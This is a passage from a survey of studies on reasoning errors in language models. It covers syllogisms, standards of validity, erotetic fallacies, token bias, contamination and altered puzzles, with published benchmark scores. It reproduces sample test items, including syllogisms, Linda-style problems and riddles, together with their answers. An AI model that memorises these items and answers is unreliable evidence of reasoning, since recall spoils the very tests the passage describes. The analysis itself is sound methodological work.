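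Using other languages and adding distractors each lowered accuracy by less than three points, but doing both lowered it by more than eleven. Many of the errors came from misreading the statements. In Spanish, Gemini read a premise meaning "not every key is an object" as "no key is an object". In English, it had trouble with "a number of". With distractors, it often chose a premise on the same subject as the conclusion instead of the one the argument needed. The checker helped little with those errors because it can only use the premises that the model selects.

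The open models that Akinfaderin and Diallo used were less accurate. Combinations of model and prompt were right on 79.5% to 89.0% of a sample of 200 training items, with content effects from 3.5 to 13.7. On 200 items, an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would have an expected content effect of 5.7 by chance, so some of these combinations may be unbiased, but others are probably biased unless their preference for one answer accounts for the excess. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. For Llama 4 Maverick, adding written-out reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised the content effect from 3.8 to 10.1.

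Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 validation items that their system got wrong and found that 10 had the wrong label in the answer key. One item had the premises that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, and the conclusion that all birds are flightless. This argument is valid but was labelled invalid, which is the mistake that belief bias would produce. The organisers seem to have removed such errors from the test set.

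To illustrate Gemini's plausibility bias, Muhamad and colleagues cite an argument that concludes that some vehicles are bikes from the premises that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles. Gemini judged it valid, but the answer key listed it as invalid. The conclusion does follow, because if all bikes are vehicles and bikes exist, as the task assumes, some vehicles must be bikes. Kartáč and colleagues found the same pattern in an argument about birds. They explain that the conclusion follows, but the argument breaks the rules for a proper syllogism because one term appears in all three statements. Gemini's answer was therefore right by the ordinary definition of validity, and the real-world truth of the conclusion may not have influenced it.

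## Errors of form in syllogisms and the two standards of validity

People also make systematic mistakes with syllogisms about A, B and C, whose conclusions are neither believable nor unbelievable. These mistakes come from the argument's form, meaning words such as "all", "some" and "not" and the order of the terms. Scoring the answers also depends on the standard of validity, because some forms are valid in traditional logic but not in modern logic.

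### Illicit conversion and the atmosphere effect

To convert a statement is to swap its two terms. This is safe with "no" and "some": if no cats are dogs, then no dogs are cats, and if some pets are cats, then some cats are pets. It isn't safe with "all" or "some are not". All dogs are animals, but not all animals are dogs. Illicit conversion is the mistake of swapping the terms anyway, and it makes this invalid argument look valid:

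All B are A. All B are C. Therefore all A are C.

The premises "all B are A" and "all B are C" do not imply that all A are C. For example, all dogs are animals and all dogs have backbones, but some animals, such as jellyfish, have no backbone. Someone who misreads the first premise as "all A are B" will think the conclusion follows.

The atmosphere effect, which the psychologists Woodworth and Sells described in 1935, is a tendency to accept conclusions that resemble the premises. A premise with "some" makes a conclusion with "some" seem right, and a negative premise does the same for a negative conclusion. For example, "some canines are pets; some pets are smart; therefore some canines are smart" may seem valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the smart pets could all be cats. The conclusion is also believable, so belief bias could lead to the same mistake. Replacing the terms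 with letters would separate the two causes.

#### What NeuBAROCO measured

Both examples of invalid arguments come from NeuBAROCO, a set of problems in English and Japanese based on a psychological test. *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 790 of these problems. The models had to say whether a conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them, or did neither. Each reply was limited to ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought.

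In English, GPT-4 got 72% of all problems right, but only 41% of those that invite illicit conversion and 51% of those that invite the atmosphere effect. Ozeki and colleagues take these gaps as signs of human-like biases. However, the right answer to every problem of these two types is "neither", and the models did badly on all kinds of "neither" problems, so it would be fairer to compare the two scores with GPT-4's score on all "neither" problems.

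| Correct answers, no worked examples in the prompt | All "neither" problems | Conversion problems | Atmosphere problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 28.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4, English | 50.3% | 40.9% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, Japanese | 3.2% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4, Japanese | 44.3% | 43.9% | 38.1% |

In English, both models did about ten points worse on the conversion problems, which fits illicit conversion, but neither showed an atmosphere effect. In Japanese, GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. With only 66 conversion problems, gaps of this size could be due to chance. The results show more clearly that the models often failed to recognise when the premises left a conclusion open. Three worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on the English "neither" problems to 62%.

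Ozeki and colleagues also gave the models 80 multiple-choice problems and compared the results with those of 440 people who had taken the test in Japanese. In Japanese, GPT-4 scored 95% and people scored 53%. But one of the options always followed from the premises, so these problems did not test GPT-4's main weakness.

GPT-4 was asked to translate 90 English problems into logical notation before answering, to test whether it misread the statements or reasoned badly from them. It translated 87 correctly but answered only 75 correctly, so most of its errors came after the translation. When it translated into the language of sets instead, one typical mistake was to read "all animals are tomatoes" to mean that the two sets are identical. This is illicit conversion, because it implies that all tomatoes are also animals.

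#### A later test with diagrams

In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?*, Ando and Mineshima (2026) gave 285 problems of the same kind to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. The models again had to answer immediately.

| Published July 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 97.9% | 81.1% |
| Conclusion contradicts the premises | 92.6% | 100% |
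| Neither | 63.2% | 25.3% |
| Conversion problems (all "neither") | 84.2% | 52.6% |

Ando and Mineshima conclude that the models often make conversion errors, because GPT-4o-mini did worse on the conversion problems than on the rest, where it scored 69.9%. But "neither" is the wrong answer to most of the rest. Both models did much better on the conversion problems than on "neither" problems in general, so illicit conversion can't be the main reason for their trouble with that answer. GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on contradictions suggests that it had trouble because it answered "contradiction" too readily.

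Euler diagrams, which show "all A are B" as one circle inside another, help people avoid illicit conversion, but they did not help these models. When diagrams were added to the text, accuracy on the conversion problems fell to 73.7% for Claude and 36.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Judging by the percentages, there were only 19 such problems, so Claude got two more wrong and GPT-4o-mini three more.

### Existential import

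All these problems assume that an argument is either valid or not. For some forms, the answer depends on what "all" means:

All hairy animals are mammals. All unicorns are hairy animals. Therefore some unicorns are mammals.

In traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies that there are unicorns, so the conclusion follows. This implication is called existential import. Modern logic follows the nineteenth-century mathematician George Boole in dropping it. The premise then means only that if anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal:

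∀x (Ux → Hx).

This is true if there are no unicorns, since nothing could then be a counterexample. The conclusion, by contrast, says that at least one thing is both a unicorn and a mammal:

∃x (Ux ∧ Mx).

Without unicorns, the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid by the modern standard. Adding the premise "there are unicorns" would make it valid.

Modern logic accepts only 15 of the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic. The other nine draw a conclusion with "some" or "some are not" from two premises with "all" or "no". Each needs an extra premise that a certain class has members. In five forms, that class is the subject of the conclusion, as in the unicorn argument. In three it is the term that the premises share, and in one it is the predicate of the conclusion.

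Both standards are legitimate. Someone who says "all my children are asleep" normally has children, so the traditional reading fits much of everyday speech. The modern reading suits mathematics and science, where people often reason about things that may not exist.

A benchmark therefore has to use one standard, and a model that uses the other will lose marks. The SemEval competition on syllogisms used the traditional standard. Theorem provers such as Prover9 use the modern one, so Kartáč and colleagues had their program add the missing statements, such as "some A are B" wherever a premise was "all A are B".

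### Which standard the models follow

In *A Syllogistic Probe* (January 2026), Zang, Ding and colleagues tested which of the two standards of validity language models use. They collected 200 sets of three terms, half of which had something that does not exist as the subject of the conclusion. They put each set into all 24 forms in both English and Chinese, which gave 9,600 arguments.

Every answer was scored by both the traditional and the modern standard. A model that accepts all 24 forms scores 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% (15/24) by the modern one. A model that strictly follows the modern standard accepts only 15 forms, so its scores are reversed. Because the standards disagree on the other nine forms, no model can score 100% by both.

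| English arguments | Subject exists: traditional | Subject exists: modern | Subject does not exist: traditional | Subject does not exist: modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |
| o3 | 62.5% | 100% | 62.6% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 97.3% | 72.9% | 89.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.0% | 92.5% | 84.1% | 78.4% |
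| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3% | 92.0% | 73.1% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 82.4% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 68.8% | 94.0% | 67.8% |

GPT-5 also scored 100% by the modern standard on the Chinese arguments. GPT-4o stayed close to the traditional standard in both languages.

However, a high traditional score may mean very little, because a model that always answered "valid" would get full marks, as it would on the 5,000 Japanese syllogisms. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, accepted nearly every argument and scored at least 99.96% in all four conditions. GPT-4o could be reasoning competently by the traditional standard, or it could just tend to answer "valid". The set can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains no arguments that both standards reject.

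The modern score is harder to get by accident, since a model has to accept 15 forms and reject nine, but a simple shortcut would work. The model could accept a conclusion with "some" only if a premise has "some", accept a negative conclusion only if a premise is negative, and otherwise accept only conclusions with "all" or "no". This rule, a version of the atmosphere effect, separates the 15 forms from the nine perfectly. GPT-5 probably did not rely on it, but ruling it out would require testing arguments like the one about smart canines.

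The prompt may also have helped. In the main test, it began with a question about whether the three terms were empty sets and an instruction to keep that in mind. Zang and colleagues report results without this question only for open models, and most of these followed the modern standard less closely without it. On English arguments with an existing subject, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 98.5% by the modern standard with the question and 86.6% without it.

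#### The shift when the subject does not exist

Gemini 3 Pro switched almost completely between the two standards of validity depending on whether the subject of the argument existed. In English, it rejected 97% of the arguments in the nine disputed forms when the subject existed, but only 4% when it did not. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted less, from 80% to 42%. Both models also shifted in Chinese.

Gemini and Claude accepted more of the arguments about things that do not exist than of those about things that do. Neither standard can justify this difference, because arguments about unicorns and about horses have the same forms. A looser reading would justify a difference in the opposite direction. Someone using knowledge of the world could accept that some horses are mammals, because horses exist, and refuse to accept that some unicorns are. That would be a sensible response to a prompt that asks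 about empty sets.

Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when a class has no members, so the models fall back on the traditional standard. Alternatively, a model might treat a premise about unicorns as part of a story in which unicorns exist. Testing either explanation would require examining the models' reasoning, but the study scored only their final answers. Whatever its cause, the shift is inconsistent, though using the traditional standard throughout would not be.

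#### Size, trained reasoning, prompting and imitation

Zang and colleagues also tested open models to find out what moves them towards the modern standard. They conclude that size is one cause, but the evidence is mixed. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 models stayed near the traditional standard at every size, apart from some of the smallest, which were too erratic to follow either. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the largest reached a modern score of 99.9%, but Qwen3-32B scored 70.5% while the slightly smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 98.5%. Something other than size must explain that difference. The smaller model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and the two may also have been trained differently.

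The evidence for trained reasoning is stronger because it compares models of the same size with and without a thinking phase.

| Modern score, English arguments, subject exists | No thinking phase | Told to reason step by step | Reasoning-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.6% | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 72.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 72.1% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.5% | 72.2% | 84.5% |
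| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 98.5% | 98.6% | 86.1% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference, except to the smallest of these models, which did worse. Trained reasoning made a large difference to the first four models but lowered the fifth model's score. Zang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the fifth model was near a turning point between the two standards, but that doesn't explain the reversal.

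Training models to imitate a reasoning model had no such effect. DeepSeek-R1 had a modern score of 88.5% on the same arguments. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on text written by R1, a method called distillation. The three that Zang and colleagues tested scored between 61.7% and 65.9% and accepted nearly every argument. These models learned to write out their reasoning as R1 does, but not to reject the nine disputed forms. The study covers only one family of distilled models.

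The base model seems to matter too. Most base models accepted the 15 undisputed forms and the nine disputed ones at nearly the same rate. Qwen3-8B-Base was the exception, accepting 84% of the undisputed forms and 57% of the disputed ones in English. Its reasoning-tuned version made the largest gain in the table, which fits the idea that training strengthened a distinction the base model already made.

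Zang and colleagues describe the move to the modern standard as progress towards rigour. The move certainly changes how models read "all", but a model that reasons better by that standard could score worse on SemEval or NeuBAROCO, where the nine disputed forms count as valid. An apparent decline in logical ability could therefore be partly a change of convention.

### Errors predicted by a theory of human reasoning

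Conversion and atmosphere each describe a different mistake. The erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus and others, is an attempt to explain many human errors with one process. "Erotetic" means "relating to questions". According to the theory, people treat a statement with "or" as a question and the next piece of information as an answer to it. They keep the alternative that best fits the answer and drop the others, sometimes too early.

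One example has two premises:

1. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
2. Sally has a king.

About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. According to the theory, the first premise raises two alternatives, one with an ace and a king and the other with a queen and a jack. The second premise mentions a king, which matches the first alternative, so people drop the second and conclude that Mary has an ace. But the premises don't rule out the second alternative. John could have a queen, another player a jack, and Sally a king, while Mary has no ace. People can avoid the mistake by asking whether the alternative they dropped might still be true.

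The order of the premises matters in this account. Someone who hears about Sally's king first has no alternatives to drop yet. When they then hear the "or" statement, they keep both of its alternatives open, so the fallacy should be less tempting.

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023), an early study, tested GPT models on 61 problems from the literature on the theory. The share of human-like fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. The problems included classics such as Wason's card task, so the models may have seen many of them in training.

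#### Generated problems

For *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 383 new reasoning problems, to avoid familiar ones. The program combined and altered logical statements until the theory predicted a fallacious conclusion, then put the result into one of twelve invented settings, such as alchemy or newly discovered planets. The study later appeared as *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026) at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

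The premises of one problem are that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. The first premise is true of any moon, so it gives no information, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts. The model was asked what, if anything, followed, and was warned that the answer might be nothing. In the published examples, models were also told to answer immediately, which discourages a chain of thought in instruction-tuned models.

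Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (two versions), GPT-4 (two versions), GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.0, 2.1, 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B (two versions), Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B, Mistral Small, Medium and Large |
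| Meta | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 Mini, Phi-4 |
| Others | Grok 2, Command R+, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, OLMo 7B |

They ranked the models by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, and calculated what share of each model's wrong answers the theory had predicted. This share tended to be larger for stronger models, but the relationship was modest. The rank correlation was 0.36 (p = 0.0265), so a model's rank accounts for about 13% of the variation.

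The result is about the mix of errors, not their number. Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the total number of predicted fallacies it committed, although the preprint's title could suggest one. They also don't claim that the models reason as people do.

Accuracy also did not rise with a model's rating. It averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7% across models. This does not mean that stronger models are no better at logic, because the program kept only problems that contained a trap. The scoring also favours caution, because any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct. A weak model could score by repeating a premise, while a stronger one could fall into the trap by attempting a more interesting conclusion.

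#### Reversing the premises

The theory's prediction about order held up better. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises, many of the fallacious answers became correct, including 68% of GPT-4.5's, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. Order does not affect what follows logically, so this is good evidence that the models were not simply applying rules of logic. The percentages may overstate the effect, because asking any question a second time can change some answers, and in the published example the invented setting also changed.

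The reported percentages and test statistics also imply roughly how many predicted fallacies each model committed with the original order. The count varied greatly even between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which committed about 26 and about 104. Claude 3.7 Sonnet committed nearly 90, and the reasoning-tuned o1-mini committed two.

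## Familiar puzzles, disguised puzzles and altered puzzles

Richardson and colleagues generated new problems because a right answer to a famous one is weak evidence of reasoning. Books, and later websites, have discussed the Linda problem since 1983, usually with the answer and an explanation. A model trained on this text can recall the solution without working it out. Researchers call it "contamination" when training data includes test items. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its answers.

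One such sign is the ability to finish a text from its opening words. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 well-known riddles and asked for the rest word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Those that reproduced more riddles also solved more, but stronger models may be better at both. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, and the less likely it was to solve a version without the trick. This is stronger evidence that memory affected the answers, because general ability would have helped with both versions.

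### Three kinds of test item

A canonical item is a problem in its famous published wording. A disguised item has the same structure and answer but different wording, such as the Linda problem retold about a student called Mary. An altered item looks like a canonical one but has a different right answer. In one canonical riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

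| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical right, disguised right | The model can apply the rule to new wording | The model recognised the original behind the disguise |
| Canonical right, disguised wrong | The model relies on familiar wording | The disguise made the problem harder or less clear |
| Canonical right, altered right | The model answers the question in front of it | The altered problem is too easy to test the rule |
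| Canonical right, altered wrong | The model recalled the famous answer | The model took the change for a typing mistake, or can't solve the new problem |
| All wrong | The model can't apply the rule | The model misunderstands the form of the question |

### Token bias in the models of 2024

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, turned such comparisons into a statistical test. They define a model as having token bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when the wording of a problem changes but the logic does not. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, on pairs of problems that differed only in wording. For most comparisons they used six prompts, with zero, one or three worked examples, each with and without a request to think step by step.

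The following results are invented to show how the test works.

| Invented results for 100 pairs | Changed version right | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 55 | 20 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 20 |

This imaginary model solves 75 originals and 60 changed versions. In 75 pairs it solves both versions or neither, so those pairs don't show which version is easier. In the other 25, it solves only the original in 20 and only the changed version in 5. If the wording made no difference, it would be equally likely to solve either version in each of these 25 pairs, like a coin toss. The chance of 20 or more heads in 25 tosses is about 0.2%, so the wording probably did matter.

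With larger numbers, researchers can use an approximation called McNemar's test:

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂),

where n₁₂ is the number of pairs with only the original right and n₂₁ the number with only the changed version right. Here z is (5 − 20) / √25 = −3, and values this far from zero seldom occur by chance. The test shows that one version was harder for the model, but not why.

Jiang and colleagues tested six hypotheses, each about a different change. The last column gives the number of combinations of model and prompt in which that change had a statistically significant effect.

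| Change | Effect that token bias predicts | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| In a conjunction, a detail that fits the person becomes an irrelevant one | better | 51 of 54 |
| The worked example is about "Bob" instead of Linda | worse | 16 of 18 |
| A celebrity's name becomes an ordinary name | better | 19 of 54 |
| Other words replace "all" and "some" in a syllogism | worse | 23 of 54 |
| A syllogism attributes its premises to respected sources | either | 36 of 54 |
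| The prompt includes a hint | better | 36 of 36 |

#### Conjunction problems

The first change had the largest effect. One problem describes Kai, a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage, and asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations. The changed version replaces the cultural preservation detail with learning to play the ukulele. GPT-4o, given no worked examples or request for reasoning, solved only the changed version in 360 of 400 pairs and only the original in 5. It therefore committed the conjunction fallacy on at least 90% of the originals, although these problems were new versions of a famous type.

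This is strong evidence of representativeness, since the model made the mistake when the detail fitted the description. It is not evidence of recall, because people make the same mistake. GPT-4o could also apply the rule once the question's subject was clear, and after three worked examples only one of the 400 pairs had different results.

Jiang and colleagues compared worked examples about Linda and Bob to test for recall. Of 500 problems, Mistral Large solved 286 only when given one worked example about Linda and 18 only when given the one about Bob. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 14 and 18 without step-by-step reasoning and 64 and 22 with it. They conclude that most models depend on the name "Linda".

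But the two examples differ in more than the name. The Bob example has a different story, about an environmentalist, and lists the conjunction first, while the Linda example lists it second. The conjunction also comes second in most of the test problems, as Jiang and colleagues describe them. A model that copied the position of the right answer from the example would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, even if the names were swapped. Such copying could account for much of the effect, unless the researchers shuffled the options before testing.

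The evidence on celebrities is weaker than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They write that famous names misled the models in every test, but their table shows a significant effect in only about a third of them. The hints did work every time, which is unsurprising. The longer hint for conjunction problems explains the fallacy and tells the model to "consistently choose the option involving a single event". Better performance after reading that is not evidence that a model cannot reason, just as it would not be for a student.

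#### Syllogisms

The syllogisms all followed the same pattern as this one: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly. This is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses. In the changed version, "all roses" became "roses" and "some" became "a subset of". With the plain prompt, Mistral Large got 48 of 200 problems right before the change but wrong after it, and none wrong before but right after. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did worse after the change, but Claude 3 Sonnet and the two Llama 3 models did not.

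The right answer to all 200 problems was "no". A phrase that made a model slightly more likely to answer "yes" would therefore have lowered its score, even if the model had never memorised the "all, some, some" pattern. That drop would still count as token bias by the definition above, but it would be little evidence of contamination.

Naming respected sources, such as Bloomberg and MIT, had opposite effects on different models. It significantly lowered accuracy in 16 tests, mostly with the GPT-4 models, and raised it in 20, including all six with Claude 3 Sonnet. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the drops in accuracy and suggest that models trust an argument more when it cites an authority, but that can't explain why the same names made other models more likely to reject the argument.

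#### Names and negations in 2026

Hasan and colleagues made similar changes to their questions about "probably" and tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, mostly without a thinking phase. Their results, published in July 2026, suggest that names now matter little. Replacing the letters X and Y with names from seven nationality groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points for 23 of the 29 models. When the occasion was changed from a party to a meeting or a celebration, accuracy on the best and worst versions differed by an average of 3.4 points.

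The form of the question mattered far more. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The two forms may differ in meaning. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Ann will probably come?" often invites agreement, so someone who thinks Ann will probably come would say "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but score "yes" as wrong. The small effects of names are therefore stronger evidence against token bias than this large gap is for it.

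### Replacing suggestive words with labels

If a stereotype causes the conjunction fallacy, removing the stereotype should prevent it. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested this by "hashing", or replacing suggestive words with meaningless labels. The test started with a disguised Linda problem from Suri and colleagues. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café. Is she more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read?

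The researchers then replaced "woman" with "X", "artist" with "b321" and "likes to read" with "4l5i". One version also explained the labels in neutral terms, for example by calling the colourful coat "a property describing their clothing style". As a control, they added the neutral descriptions to the real words.

| Correct answers, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (Copilot) | Gemini | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
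| Original words | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Labels with neutral descriptions | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Labels with fewer descriptions | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Original words with neutral descriptions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-3.5 never solved the café problem in its original wording, although Peruchini and Teixeira found that it nearly always solved the real Linda problem. This contrast is consistent with the model recalling the famous Linda problem. The café problem also makes the error especially tempting, because a woman who reads in cafés almost certainly likes to read, so the conjunction is only slightly less probable than "artist" alone.

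Across the four models, the labels raised the number of correct answers from 0 of 80 to 13 of 40 on one version and 14 of 40 on the other. However, GPT-4 and Gemini each did well on the version that the other failed. Some models still made the error with labels, so a stereotype can't be its only cause. One of Gemini's explanations points to another cause, a misunderstanding of the conjunction rule itself. In that explanation, the added label made the option more specific and therefore more likely.

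Chadimová and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. However, each model answered the same few prompts repeatedly, and 19 of Gemini's 20 answers counted as wrong on the original were refusals to choose. A later version of the study also tests two reasoning-tuned models on the original words. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking answered correctly in all ten attempts and o3-mini in six.

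### Altered puzzles

Disguising a problem can accidentally make it harder. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by slightly changing 97 famous puzzles from the internet so that the answers became obvious.

Their altered Linda problem adds one sentence to the description: "She is active in the feminist movement." The options are that Linda is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is right because the description states it. OpenAI's reasoning-tuned model o1 answered that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller. It identified the Linda problem, set out the two options of the "classic form", and correctly explained why a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, but it applied this conclusion to a question in which neither option was a conjunction.

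The table gives results for seven of the ten models. Four people checked the answers by hand and counted the replies to altered puzzles that wrongly included assumptions or steps from the original puzzles. They could not count such replies for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| Published July 2025 | Original puzzles right | Altered puzzles right | Replies with material from the original (of 97) |
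|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted |

Every model did worse on the altered puzzles, even though they were easier than the originals. In 22 replies, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle and so got the altered one wrong. These replies are the study's best evidence of recall, because the steps irrelevant to the altered puzzle almost certainly came from a memorized solution to the original.

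Malek and colleagues told the people who altered the puzzles to check that large models got the new version wrong, and to try another change if the models got it right. The 97 altered puzzles were therefore selected to make large models fail. They show that some changes to famous puzzles defeat strong models, but the percentages don't estimate how often a random change would.

#### Disguising the altered puzzles

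A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the new problem. To test this, Malek and colleagues disguised 64 of the altered puzzles. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour, and the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. In the disguised version, the chameleons become football fans who switch clubs.

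All nine models in this comparison did better on the disguised versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Malek and colleagues infer that the familiar wording contributed to the errors, since the logic was unchanged.

Their method favoured this result, however. They used o1 and a Gemini model to write the disguised versions, and asked for a new draft whenever a model failed to solve its own. The altered puzzles had been chosen partly because models failed them and the disguised ones partly because models solved them, so some improvement would be likely even without any recall. A fairer comparison would use all the altered and disguised versions that people judged to be correct, whether or not a model had solved them.

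#### Riddles without a trick

Fascendini and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in June 2026, using the 30 riddles and their altered versions. The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers say they ran all of them without a thinking phase. On average, the models solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered riddles. In nine out of ten errors on altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as having a trick when it had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest.

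People showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles. Part of this reversal comes from the design, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle. The human score on the originals therefore measures how well people solve new riddles, while the models' score includes riddles they could recite. The altered riddles allow a better comparison. They are slightly odd questions, since "How is this possible?" suggests that there is something to explain, but most people still answered them correctly.

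The same thing can happen in mathematics. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes tests that change a familiar problem to ask for a different quantity, and models sometimes still give the original answer. One model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, but then changed it to 20, the answer to the original, on the grounds that a number of feet can't be negative. Such errors were more common on older problem sets than on recent ones, as one would expect if the older problems had appeared more often in training data.

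### Counterintuitive probability problems

Avena and colleagues used disguised and altered items in their June 2026 study of probability. They tested eight models, each with and without chain of thought, for a total of 16 configurations. The models were ChatGPT 5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1, GLM 5, Grok 4, Kimi 2.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each configuration answered every problem four times.

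The 50 standard exercises came from an Italian university textbook. Average accuracy on these was 0.96, and nine configurations scored above 0.99. On 20 counterintuitive problems, average accuracy was 0.59, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 with chain of thought, reached 0.84. Most of the counterintuitive problems need only elementary probability, so a lack of mathematical knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap.

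Contamination may explain some of the gap in accuracy between the textbook exercises and the counterintuitive problems. Avena and colleagues reworded the well-known counterintuitive problems to prevent recall, but they don't report doing the same with the textbook exercises. The counterintuitive set is also small, so each problem counts for five percentage points of a model's score, and they chose or wrote the problems to mislead. We therefore can't infer from an accuracy of 0.59 how often models go wrong on probability questions in general.

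Chain of thought helped every model except Mistral Large 3 on the counterintuitive problems. It made only a modest difference on the standard ones, where there was little room for improvement.

#### Classic paradoxes in disguise

The researchers also tested the canonical versions of some problems. Nearly all the answers were right, except on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the same problems were disguised. Several configurations without chain of thought had the worst results, including those of GLM 5, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 3.

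The measured drop may understate or overstate the effect of recall. Because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem and said so, the disguised scores still include some recall. But a new story can be longer or harder to follow than the original, and this alone may lower a model's score. Avena and colleagues left one problem out of the comparison because the new version clearly took more work to solve. They treat the drop as a relative indicator, not an exact measure of reasoning.

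#### A Monty Hall problem in which switching is wrong

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and the other two hide animals. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with an animal behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times out of three.

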